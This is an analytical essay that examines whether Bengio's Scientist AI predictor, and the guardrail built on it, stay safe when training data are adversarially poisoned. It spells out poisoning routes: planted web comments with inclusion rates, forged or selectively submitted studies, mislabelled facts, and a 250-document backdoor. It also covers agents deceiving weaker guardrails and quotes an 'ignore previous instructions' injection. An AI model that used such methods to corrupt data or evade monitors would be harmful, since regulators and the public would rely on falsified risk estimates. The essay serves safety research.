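# Can a Pure Predictor Stay Safe When Its Training Data Has Been Adversarially Shaped?

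## What a pure predictor is and how its data can be attacked

A pure predictor is an AI system that outputs probabilities for questions and does not choose its outputs to bring about an outcome. Asked whether a bridge will hold a certain load, it returns a probability, and its design does not favour any answer for its effect on what people do. Some researchers want to build advanced AI this way because they think a system without goals would have no motive to deceive anyone. One such proposal is Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

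A pure predictor learns from data, much of it produced by people with their own interests. Data poisoning means adding, altering or selecting training data to change what a model learns. If a pure predictor's safety depends on nobody having done this, then its lack of goals does less to ensure safety than it seems to.

### Predicting and acting

An agent chooses its actions based on their expected consequences. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero aims to build a system with high intelligence, few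 affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

Goal-directedness is the least familiar of these, and Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate it with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. A classifier that only learns to assign its training data the highest possible likelihood has no preference among the classes. If an engineer doubles the weight on one class by hand, the classifier has a preference for that class. By the same standard, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed, though developers can easily make it goal-directed through further training or the software they build around it.

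A predictor can forecast that a fraudster will lie, and even what the lie will be, without lying to the person who asked. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for Scientist AI on this distinction between predicting an agent and being one.

Today's leading models first learn to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, and then go through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), argues that both stages produce goal-seeking behaviour that nobody specified. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps toward almost any goal, so even a harmless-looking goal can lead a capable system to resist shutdown. A system without goals is appealing because these steps would serve no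 purpose for it. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only if training really produces a system without goals.

### From oracle AI to Scientist AI

The idea is older than LawZero. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, which affects the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. A capable oracle with aims of its own could use its answers to flatter, bribe or blackmail its keepers into giving it more control, and physically isolating it would not prevent this.

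Much of the early work therefore tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed and had its own aims. Scientist AI instead tries to train a system that never develops preferences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains observations and assigns probabilities to its explanations. It was meant to speed up scientific research, check the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and help build still more capable AI safely. The 2026 paper added a formal safety argument, which Bengio summarized in an interview with 80,000 Hours as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The paper's main training rule, consequence-invariance, is that training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers.

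### A compound, its maker and some probabilities

Suppose a regulator relies on a pure predictor to decide whether an industrial compound may be released. The predictor was trained on toxicology journals, company filings and the web, and it estimates the probability that the compound is harmful. A guardrail is a check that withholds an answer or action when the predicted increase in harm is too large. Here, it blocks the release if the estimated probability is above 5%. The compound is harmful, but its maker wants to sell it anyway and plants reports that it is harmless.

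Four terms describe what the predictor is supposed to do with those reports.

- The prior is the probability a reasoner assigns before taking the data into account. If one in ten comparable compounds has proved harmful, a reasonable prior for this one is 10%.
- The posterior is the probability after taking the data into account. Say a study finds damage in 40% of harmful compounds and, mistakenly, in 10% of harmless ones. Among 100 such compounds it would flag 4 of the 10 harmful ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so after one finding of damage the posterior is 4 in 13, or about 31%.
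- Calibration is the property that events given probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. Of all the compounds that a calibrated predictor rates at 10%, one in ten turns out to be harmful.
- A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which honest probabilities score best, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely expects 0.58 points for reporting 70%, 0.50 for reporting 90% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

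*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of that quadratic rule. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, the score is 2*p<sub>i</sub>* minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. The other common choice, the logarithmic rule, gives a score of log *p<sub>i</sub>*. Developers already use the negative of this score as the loss they minimise when training large language models.

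Calibration and good scores don't guarantee that forecasts are true when someone has tampered with the recorded outcomes, because both are measured against that record. If the maker has falsified the record to show a poisonous compound as safe, a forecast of a 2% chance of harm scores better than a forecast of 60%, and training pushes the predictor toward 2%.

### Whose goals steer the answer

Whether a predictor has goals of its own is a separate question from whether somebody else's goals can steer its answers, though people often merge the two. A predictor could pass the test for hidden goals and still give the regulator exactly the answers the maker wants the regulator to hear.

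In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when the prior, the type of model and the data fix its outputs, with no influence from the effects those outputs will have. This definition rules out a predictor that distorts its answers for reasons of its own, but they add that an honest predictor can still be wrong. Because its outputs depend on the data, anyone who controls the data has some control over the outputs. In the compound case, the predictor may report 1% because the planted reports support that figure, and the guardrail would then work correctly but use a wrong number.

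The safety argument made by LawZero's researchers requires that nobody has adversarially curated the observations. They treat a deliberately engineered prior or data-collection process as a separate concern. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, also limits the safety argument to hidden goals in the predictor and leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

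Because the predictor has no goals, the maker cannot bribe it or strike a deal with it, which is an advantage over a human inspector. But an inspector who finds a filing suspicious can order a new test. A Scientist AI, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe it, averages over the theories that fit its data and has no drive to run experiments to decide between them. The people or software around it must initiate any search for new evidence.

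### Five ways to shape the data

Published taxonomies divide these attacks in several ways. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts them partly by what the attacker controls, which may be the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the source code. For a predictor that weighs evidence, it is more useful to sort them by what they do to the evidence.

The maker can flood the training data with false claims by paying for thousands of posts and comments that call the compound harmless. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet full of text saying the Earth is flat. A model that learns directly from such text will repeat the claim, and every extra copy makes the problem worse. Their remedy is contextualization, which records such a statement as something a source said, without treating it as true or false.

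Flooding looks practical. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. When they replaced the real comments with planted text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together, these figures imply that planted text would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training collection they used for comparison (0.067%). Some developers now have a model rewrite the text before training, and about two-thirds of plain false claims kept their meaning through this step, more than strange-looking attack strings did.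 The estimate rests on simulated comments and a single filtering pipeline, and spam protection on live sites could lower it.

An attacker can succeed by **planting a few targeted records** where little other evidence exists. The study described earlier finds damage in 40% of harmful compounds and 10% of harmless ones, so it comes out clean for 60% and 90% of them respectively. Each clean result therefore favours harmlessness by three to two. Two forged clean studies, taken at face value, lower the probability of harm from 10% to about 4.7%. This is below the 5% limit, so the guardrail lets the compound through.

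NIST uses the term targeted poisoning for attacks on a model's behaviour in a few chosen cases. A related attack, the backdoor, makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which automated commenting could do.

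**An attacker can mislead a predictor by selecting which true records to include.** The maker runs 20 independent studies of its harmful compound, of which 12 come out clean and 8 find damage, and submits only the 12. A predictor that takes the submission at face value lowers its probability that the compound is harmful from 10% to less than 0.1%. With all 20 studies, the same calculation gives 98%. Checking each submitted study for accuracy would find no errors, because the maker forged nothing and only left out the other 8. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts reducing the training data as its own form of poisoning.

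Regulators have faced a similar problem without any AI. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review 25 years after publishing it. The review had found no cancer risk from glyphosate, the main ingredient in Roundup weedkiller. It relied only on unpublished studies by Monsanto, glyphosate's maker, according to *Journal Retracts Key Paper Claiming Glyphosate Not Linked to Cancer*, a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The journal also found that Monsanto employees may have ghostwritten the paper, so the complaint was not only about the selection of studies. A researcher who had requested the retraction, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, said the affair showed how vulnerable regulators are to this kind of corporate influence. The journal's co-editor-in-chief has since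 ruled out reversing the decision, and the publisher is investigating two more glyphosate papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

**Corrupting the labels or the software that processes the data.** Even if the studies are complete and accurate when they arrive, an attacker with access to the labels can mark toxic samples as safe. One with access to the code can alter the training program or, as NIST points out, one of the third-party libraries it depends on, many of which are open source. Scientist AI also uses a label to distinguish direct measurements from claims, and that label deserves particular protection. Changing it on the maker's press release would turn the maker's claim that the compound is harmless into an observed fact.

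An attack on the processing stage can do harm without making the predictor's answer flatly wrong. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, mentions poisoning that degrades a model's confidence or calibration and leaves the labels untouched. This can be enough to defeat a guardrail with a fixed limit. If the limit is between 4% and 6%, a predictor that reports 4% when its evidence supports 6% has made a small error, but the guardrail lets the compound go on sale.

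An attacker can also let the predictor's own outputs influence later data. Once the regulator has released the compound because of its low rating, funders may see little reason to pay for more toxicology. The maker quotes the rating in its brochures, trade magazines quote the brochures, and all of it is on the web when developers collect the next training set. That set then contains the original forgeries along with newer documents that support them, some written in good faith. Consequence-invariant training does not fully prevent this. Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of deployed answers out of the current training run, but they allow observations of those effects into the dataset for a later one, as ordinary records labeled with their sources. Those labels help only if they show that the brochure, the magazine and the predictor's earlier rating all go back to the same planted reports.

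A forecast can also change the event it describes, as when a published election forecast sways voters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the usual incentive for honest forecasting can then fail, even when every record in the training data is genuine.

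## What the Scientist AI safety proof assumes about its data

The formal safety argument for Scientist AI compares a trained predictor with a target, the set of answers that training pushes the predictor toward. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that departs from this target in a harmful way. They do not prove that the target is harmless. Poisoned data can change the target, and a predictor that matches it perfectly will reproduce that change.

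### From raw text to a target

A scaffold surrounds the predictor. It is ordinary software that selects which questions the predictor gets and which answers are released. The guardrail is part of the scaffold and relies entirely on the same neural network for its knowledge. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, it uses the network to estimate how likely harm would be if an answer were released. If the network has learned something false, both an answer and the check on that answer can therefore be wrong.

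Before training, contextualization sorts every record into factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proved statement. Anything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a company's statement that its product is safe as an example of a communication act.

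After this step every record should be true, if only in the narrow sense that somebody made the claim. The dataset is then treated as a list of true statements and is used to infer what kind of world would have produced them. The prior covers a huge range of causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact depends on others, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Updating the prior on a dataset of *n* records gives the posterior *P<sub>n</sub>*. The predictor is trained to match *P<sub>n</sub>*, with a loss that is zero if it does so on every question and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute *P<sub>n</sub>* exactly for a dataset of realistic size, so a real predictor will only approximate it.

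Outside mathematics and the laboratory sciences, most records are communication acts, so the design needs a way to infer facts from claims. For each claim in a record, a second trained model called the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true among its explanations, and the predictor must give that possibility a probability. For example, ten press releases might call a compound safe because it is safe, or because its maker paid for them. Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to be judged more probable, since a single fact can account for many records of different kinds. They present this as an assumption to be tested by experiment.

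### Training without regard to consequences

Consequence-invariant training prevents information about the effects of deployed answers from influencing the loss, the rule for updating the network, or the choice among saved versions of it. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. For example, when asked what would happen if it published a certain rating, it treats the publication as an intervention, an event set from outside, and forecasts the result.

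The paper also states the rule mathematically. The possible futures can be relabelled without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A consequence-invariant predictor gives matching answers before and after such a relabelling, so it cannot favour one future over its equally likely counterpart.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down one step at a time. If the predictor announces a chance of a move up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could use this influence to steer the number. To bring it to +5, the predictor would have to favour "up" at both +3 and −3. Invariance rules this out because the set-up is symmetric around 0, so favouring "up" at +3 requires favouring "down" equally at −3. Steering toward 0 remains possible, since 0 is its own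 mirror image. The protection also requires a prior that treats both sides equally. If the prior favours one side, the symmetry is lost and invariance no longer rules out steering toward that side.

*P<sub>n</sub>* itself passes the test. The records lie in the past, and the relabelling changes neither the past nor the prior, so the posterior gives matching answers. This proof works for any fixed dataset, wherever the records came from. A posterior based on forged toxicology reports is therefore as consequence-invariant as one based on honest reports.

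### The guardrail and the bound

Designers first describe a harmful event *H* in ordinary language. For each candidate answer, the predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the system releases the answer and the probability if it gives no answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of *H* by a threshold α or more. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a probability of one half and about −6.9 for a probability of 0.001.

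In the proof, a predictor is "dangerous" if all the answers it releases past the guardrail together raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a second threshold, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with releasing nothing. This comparison uses probabilities from *P<sub>n</sub>*, not the true probabilities.

The central theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

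The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band at random initialization, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound follows from a weighted average over the bands, so the hard part is showing that *R*<sub>shell</sub> and *C*<sub>bad</sub> are small.

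The argument for a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where *H* is severe psychological harm to a group of initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to wear each user down over many turns, and the guardrail would have to pass each turn as safe. With 100 users and 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 in a given band makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction making all of them is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

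An appendix makes this argument geometrically. A predictor's errors form a direction in a space with about as many dimensions as there are possible questions, and only a few of them matter for any one harmful plan. In a high-dimensional space, random directions almost never line up with a small chosen set of dimensions. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, then on average 1% of a random error's squared length falls in those 100. If the plan needs 5%, at most about 10<sup>−90</sup> of predictors are suitable, by the appendix's formula. This calculation assumes every direction is equally common within a band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss, because such directions take up much of the band.

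For *C*<sub>bad</sub>, the argument is that training does not select predictors for being dangerous. It could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they shared some property that affects training, such as the size of their gradients (which the optimizer uses to decide how to change the network).

Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by finding many dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss, but finding none would not confirm it. In April 2026, before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that harm of this kind would be "astronomically unlikely". The published theorem supports his statement only if one assumes that both factors are tiny.

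### Where the proof relies on the data

The paper's safety case has four ingredients, one of which is the condition that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm. The rest of the case depends on this condition because every later definition refers to *P<sub>n</sub>*.

Bengio and colleagues return to the condition when they require the dataset to be informative, meaning that as it grows, it must come to reveal as much about how the world works as all the observable facts together would. They believe that engineering the data would be difficult, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They leave such attacks outside the scope of their analysis.

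The point about accidents is reasonable but doesn't apply to an adversary. The difficulty must depend on how much other evidence exists, and the maker in the compound case only had to hold back 8 of 20 studies. Informativeness doesn't help much either, because it describes a dataset that grows without limit, while the regulator has to decide with the records available this year.

The framework includes variables for which record entered the dataset at each position, but it treats them as exogenous, so its causal models do not explain how they came about. The predictor can still give weight to the possibility that a company submitted only its good results, because the submission is a recorded act with a source. But those causal models do not cover a curator who chooses which records reach the dataset.

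Because the proof treats every record as true, it also depends on factual labels being correct. Conditioning on a record gives it probability 1 under *P<sub>n</sub>*, however poorly it fits the other data. If a forged measurement is labelled factual, the posterior therefore gives probability only to worlds in which the measurement is real. According to the paper, such labelling errors should be rare. The paper recommends quality checks and extra caution where these errors matter.

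Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would assign these labels by source, perhaps to a whole database at once, without examining individual statements. This makes the pipeline practical, but an attacker who gets into one trusted database would have their statements labeled as factual automatically. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether mistakes among the verified facts would matter, as long as they were not massively and systematically biased. Bengio replied that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. He also granted that scientific data might contain noise, or that an experimenter might have cheated.

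That answer is convincing for random errors. Suppose a database covers 10,000 compounds and 10 of its entries are wrong. The predictor's average accuracy hardly changes, whether the wrong entries are random or are the 10 products of one dishonest company. But in the second case, the guardrail fails on every product that company sells.

Finally, the proof assumes that even a perfect copy of *P<sub>n</sub>* would be safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call this condition guardrail adequacy and say plainly that it is an additional assumption. They worry that increases in risk from separate answers could accumulate. With α at 0.1, the guardrail would let through 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If these increases add up, the total is 9, enough to raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.89. A real deployment would need a limit on total risk as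 well as on each answer.

Adequacy has a further weakness when the data are poisoned, because the harm estimates used to check it come from *P<sub>n</sub>* itself. A posterior that wrongly estimates its answers to be harmless easily meets the condition.

### The compound case in numbers

Let *H* be serious harm to the public from the compound. If the system withholds its rating, the regulator keeps the compound off the market and the probability of *H* is 0.001, perhaps from a leak at the factory. If the system releases a favourable rating, the regulator allows sales and the true probability of *H* is 0.3. Suppose the guardrail's threshold α is 0.5, and assume that *P<sub>n</sub>* would get both probabilities right from unpoisoned records. The maker has poisoned the records, so *P<sub>n</sub>* gives 0.001 in both cases.

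| | Honest records | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| *P<sub>n</sub>*'s probability of harm if the system withholds the rating | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *P<sub>n</sub>*'s probability of harm if it releases the rating | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Predicted rise in log-odds | 6.1 | 0 |
| Guardrail's decision | withhold | release |
| True rise in log-odds from that decision | 0 | 6.1 |

The true rise in log-odds is about 6.1, from −6.91 (a probability of 0.001) to −0.85 (a probability of 0.3). This is roughly twelve times what the guardrail is meant to allow.

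Suppose training succeeds completely, so the predictor equals *P<sub>n</sub>* and its loss is zero. It is consequence-invariant and has no hidden goal. It also isn't dangerous in the technical sense, because under *P<sub>n</sub>*, releasing the rating does not increase harm. Guardrail adequacy holds for this event as well. The theorem remains true, but the public still faces a 30% chance of serious harm.

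More training would not help, because it would penalize a predictor for answering 0.3, even though that answer is right about the world. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the expected penalty on this question would be about 0.35 for answering 0.3 and zero for the wrong answer. The paper also has a simpler fallback argument, which drops the two factors and relies on the predictor approaching *P<sub>n</sub>* as computing power grows. With poisoned records, that argument shows only that the predictor approaches the maker's figure.

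LawZero's announcement of the paper described accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. Accuracy here means closeness to *P<sub>n</sub>*. The two do reinforce each other as long as *P<sub>n</sub>* is close to the truth about harm, but in the compound case the predictor closest to *P<sub>n</sub>* lets the compound through.

### When the adversary supplies the coordination

According to the sparsity argument, thousands of coordinated errors would need a source, because training does not reward them. An adversary who controls part of the data is one possible source.

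In the example of the chatbot and its 10,000 verdicts, suppose a company that profits from the chatbot plants studies reporting that its emotionally intense style is good for lonely people. Many of the verdicts depend on whether that claim is true, so they can all be wrong together if the posterior assigns it a high probability. The chance of the whole pattern of errors is then roughly the chance that the planting works. If that chance is one in 100, the relevant number is 10<sup>−2</sup> rather than 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

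The design of Scientist AI makes a successfully planted falsehood more powerful. Training encourages the predictor to explain many records through one shared fact and penalizes answers that contradict each other. This makes it hard for scattered errors to line up by chance, but once the predictor accepts a false fact, the same training pressure spreads it to every answer that depends on it. An attacker can therefore corrupt many answers by planting one false belief, without having to plan each lie separately.

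The same pressure also hinders the maker, because a planted fact has to fit with measurements and reports from elsewhere. To get such a predictor to predict as if arsenic were harmless, the maker would have to outweigh a large and varied body of evidence. It would be much easier to mislead the predictor about a new compound with only three published studies.

The compound case doesn't need many errors. The safety argument covers harms that require either many departures from *P<sub>n</sub>* or very large ones, and an answer of 0.001 where *P<sub>n</sub>* is 0.3 would be a very large one. Poisoning moves *P<sub>n</sub>* itself to 0.001, so the same answer is no longer a departure, and the theorem only addresses how rarely predictors depart from *P<sub>n</sub>*.

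An adversary might instead leave *P<sub>n</sub>* unchanged and interfere with how training approaches it. The case for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> assumes that any link between dangerous predictors and the properties training responds to is accidental. An adversary could create such a link deliberately by designing records whose gradients favour a chosen pattern of errors. Tampering with the network's starting weights could raise *R*<sub>shell</sub> in a similar way. Under the paper's definitions, both attacks would increase the factors and so weaken the bound, but this would go unnoticed because nobody can compute the factors.

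The argument still holds for the predictor's own conduct. A predictor trained as the paper requires has no incentive to improvise when the regulator asks something unexpected, or to look for new ways to help the maker, as a corrupt human adviser could. The maker therefore has to anticipate the important questions and prepare the evidence beforehand, and an unforeseen question may lead to an answer that exposes the plan. This makes the attack harder, but how much harder depends on how many questions the regulator asks and how much independent evidence bears on them.

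### What the authors say about poisoning

Bengio and colleagues expect their design to be partly robust to poisoned data. A poisoned record is evidence only that some source made a statement, and the predictor still has to weigh the claim in it against other explanations. They apply the same reasoning to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text that an AI system reads. A contextualized predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a source wrote rather than as a command to follow.

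This improves on training directly on raw text, especially when the poison consists of claims from identifiable sources and other evidence is plentiful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out attacks that systematically affect the training data or corrupt the contextualization software itself, and they leave these to future work. They argue that when an explanation of the data contains a malicious agent, an honest posterior would assign a high probability to that agent's harms, which should make the guardrail stricter.

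In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" for any guardrail, because no guardrail is perfect and a determined opponent will find the gaps. He had in mind an AI agent trained to get past the guardrail. His solution is for one developer to train both the agent and the guardrail, so that the agent never learns to exploit the places where the guardrail is unsure. That solution does not work for data poisoning, because LawZero can decide how to train its own agent but does not control the companies and governments whose writing ends up in the dataset.

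Lu and Bengio's more promising answer is to treat the predictor as one layer among several, alongside ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and human approval for risky actions. In the compound case, requiring a public laboratory to test every new compound before sale would catch the error, because the maker does not influence that laboratory's results. A second AI model trained on the same journals and filings would probably miss it.

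The proof also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but withholding one can cause harm. For example, a competitor could plant reports that a good medicine is toxic, and the guardrail would then block a favourable rating that patients need. Bengio and colleagues note that such settings require a separate analysis.

### Objections from outside

Much of the outside criticism concerns whether Scientist AI would work. One early complaint about the 2025 design was that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make worse forecasts, because it describes a world it isn't part of. The 2026 paper largely answers this by letting the predictor forecast what would happen if it released a given answer. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the scaffold then has to choose among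 them by rules that outsiders can audit.

Critics have also argued that nobody can learn causes by observation alone. Two quantities may rise together because one causes the other or because a third causes both, and often only an experiment can show which. If so, a system that never acts would be a poor scientist. Some defenders reply that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects. Bengio answered in the interview that the predictor can learn from records of actions anyone has taken, and that a scaffold can query it for the most informative new experiment.

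These replies make the objection less serious for capability, but they raise the question of trust again, because a predictor that learns causes from other people's experiments depends on those people to report them honestly. Running new experiments under independent control would reduce that dependence, but it would also make the system around the predictor more like an agent.

Another objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent, because anyone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carry that action out. Bengio does not dispute this, and LawZero plans to build agents this way, with the guardrail checking each action. The paper's guarantee covers the predictor but not the systems people build on it.

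Wiblin raised the concern that an agent could outwit a less intelligent guardrail monitoring it, and Bengio agreed that this could happen. He expects a guardrail to need less computing power than a general system because it specializes in predicting harm, but thinks a full Scientist AI agent would need resources similar to those of the leading models. A capable agent could also introduce misleading evidence into the data through the reports, code comments or web pages it writes.

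Wiblin also doubted that a predictor trained on verified facts mainly from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences would accurately estimate whether claims in psychology or politics are true. Bengio replied that the verified facts mostly teach the predictor how to express a claim about the world rather than a claim about what someone said. If that skill doesn't carry over to other fields, he expects the predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would make the guardrail cautious. That is plausible when evidence is thin, but the predictor may be confident and wrong when someone has supplied plenty of one-sided evidence.

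A more basic difficulty is that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in words. Researchers call the problem of finding out what a model believes "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor has to score each one. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, and they rely on the sparsity argument for the rest.

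Other critics accept the theory but doubt the timing. Wiblin raised the argument that patching today's systems might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, a larger gain than using a better design to cut it from 10% to zero. Bengio answered that people can pursue both, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him.

### Revision and progress toward a working system

LawZero has revised the paper since its release. The introduction posted on its website in July describes consequence-invariant training as avoiding any loop in which deployment outcomes affect the selection of future predictors. The revised version states the requirement as a ban on explicit training signals that depend on consequences, and it still excludes data-selection attacks from its scope.

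A working system will take longer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to release its contextualization software first, along with a small guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing open model (training it further on new data). He said the mathematical guarantees would not cover a fine-tuned model, because they require training from scratch. Such a model would also inherit the influence of its original training data, including any poisoned examples. LawZero plans to measure whether deception declines as fine-tuning continues. Separately, it plans to train models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size.

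On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. In September, Lu and Bengio still wrote of its "design requirements", and in November Be Giant said researchers were building the system.

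## Harm bounds for Bayesian predictors and imitators

The *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub> theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates, so it does not detect when poisoned data have shifted the posterior. Earlier work tries to bound the true probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume that a guardrail has access to exact posteriors and ask how it should use them when several theories fit the data.

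The problem resembles one faced by a committee of experts whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the other members can outweigh a correct warning. If it adopts the highest forecast of harm, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that forecast. But one member with a far-fetched theory could then block every action, so the guardrail ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible.

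### The bounds and their assumptions

A theory τ is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, and τ<sub>true</sub> is the theory that generated them. *D* stands for the observations so far, *x* for the context (such as a proposed action) and *H* for harm. *P*(τ) is a theory's prior, *P*(τ | *D*) its posterior, and *P*(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) the probability of harm under that theory.

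**Independent data.** Suppose every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Let τ<sub>c</sub> be the theory with the largest product *P*(τ | *D*) × *P*(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*). Then, with probability 1, there is some number of observations *N* after which

*P*(*H* | *x*, τ<sub>true</sub>, *D*) ≤ *P*(*H* | *x*, τ<sub>c</sub>, *D*).

This works because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. If another theory has a larger product, it must assign harm a higher probability than the true theory does. The result does not give a value for *N*, so it cannot be used to check whether a guardrail has enough data.

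**The general case.** Observations may also depend on one another, as when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never pull ahead of its rivals, but its posterior is unlikely to collapse. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never falls below δ × *P*(τ<sub>true</sub>). A weak bound follows, with the same probability:

The probability of harm under the true theory, *P*(*H* | *x*, τ<sub>true</sub>, *D*), is at most the largest value of *P*(τ | *D*) × *P*(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) over all theories τ, divided by δ × *P*(τ<sub>true</sub>).

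The divisor is often so small that the right-hand side exceeds 1, which makes the bound useless. A stronger version uses a cautious set of theories, whose size depends on a number α between 0 and 1. Rank the theories by posterior. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ × *P*(τ<sub>true</sub>), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and in all contexts,

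*P*(*H* | *x*, τ<sub>true</sub>, *D*) ≤ the largest *P*(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) of any theory in the cautious set.

All these bounds assume that τ<sub>true</sub> is one of the theories considered and has a positive prior. The theories must be countable, meaning they could be listed one by one, as computer programs can. The independent-data result also requires that no two theories make the same predictions. To choose α, the designers need some idea of the size of the true theory's prior, although they don't know which theory is true.

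Even when all this holds, a more cautious guardrail leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from. In a simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a limit set off an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible reward vectors, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0 and allowed frequent explosions when α was near 1. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior.

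Computing the posterior is another obstacle. In a 2024 Alignment Forum post introducing the paper under the same title, one of its authors agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part.

### Three theories about a compound

Suppose the regulator's predictor considers three theories about the compound, and the third is correct. The guardrail blocks release if the estimated probability of serious harm is above 5%. The data starts with ten honest studies, four of which find damage. The maker then adds forged studies that show no damage.

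| | Harmless | Doubtful | Harmful (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a study finds damage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of serious harm after release | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Posterior after the 10 honest studies | 11.5% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Posterior after 10 forged studies | 43.9% | 53.3% | 2.8% |
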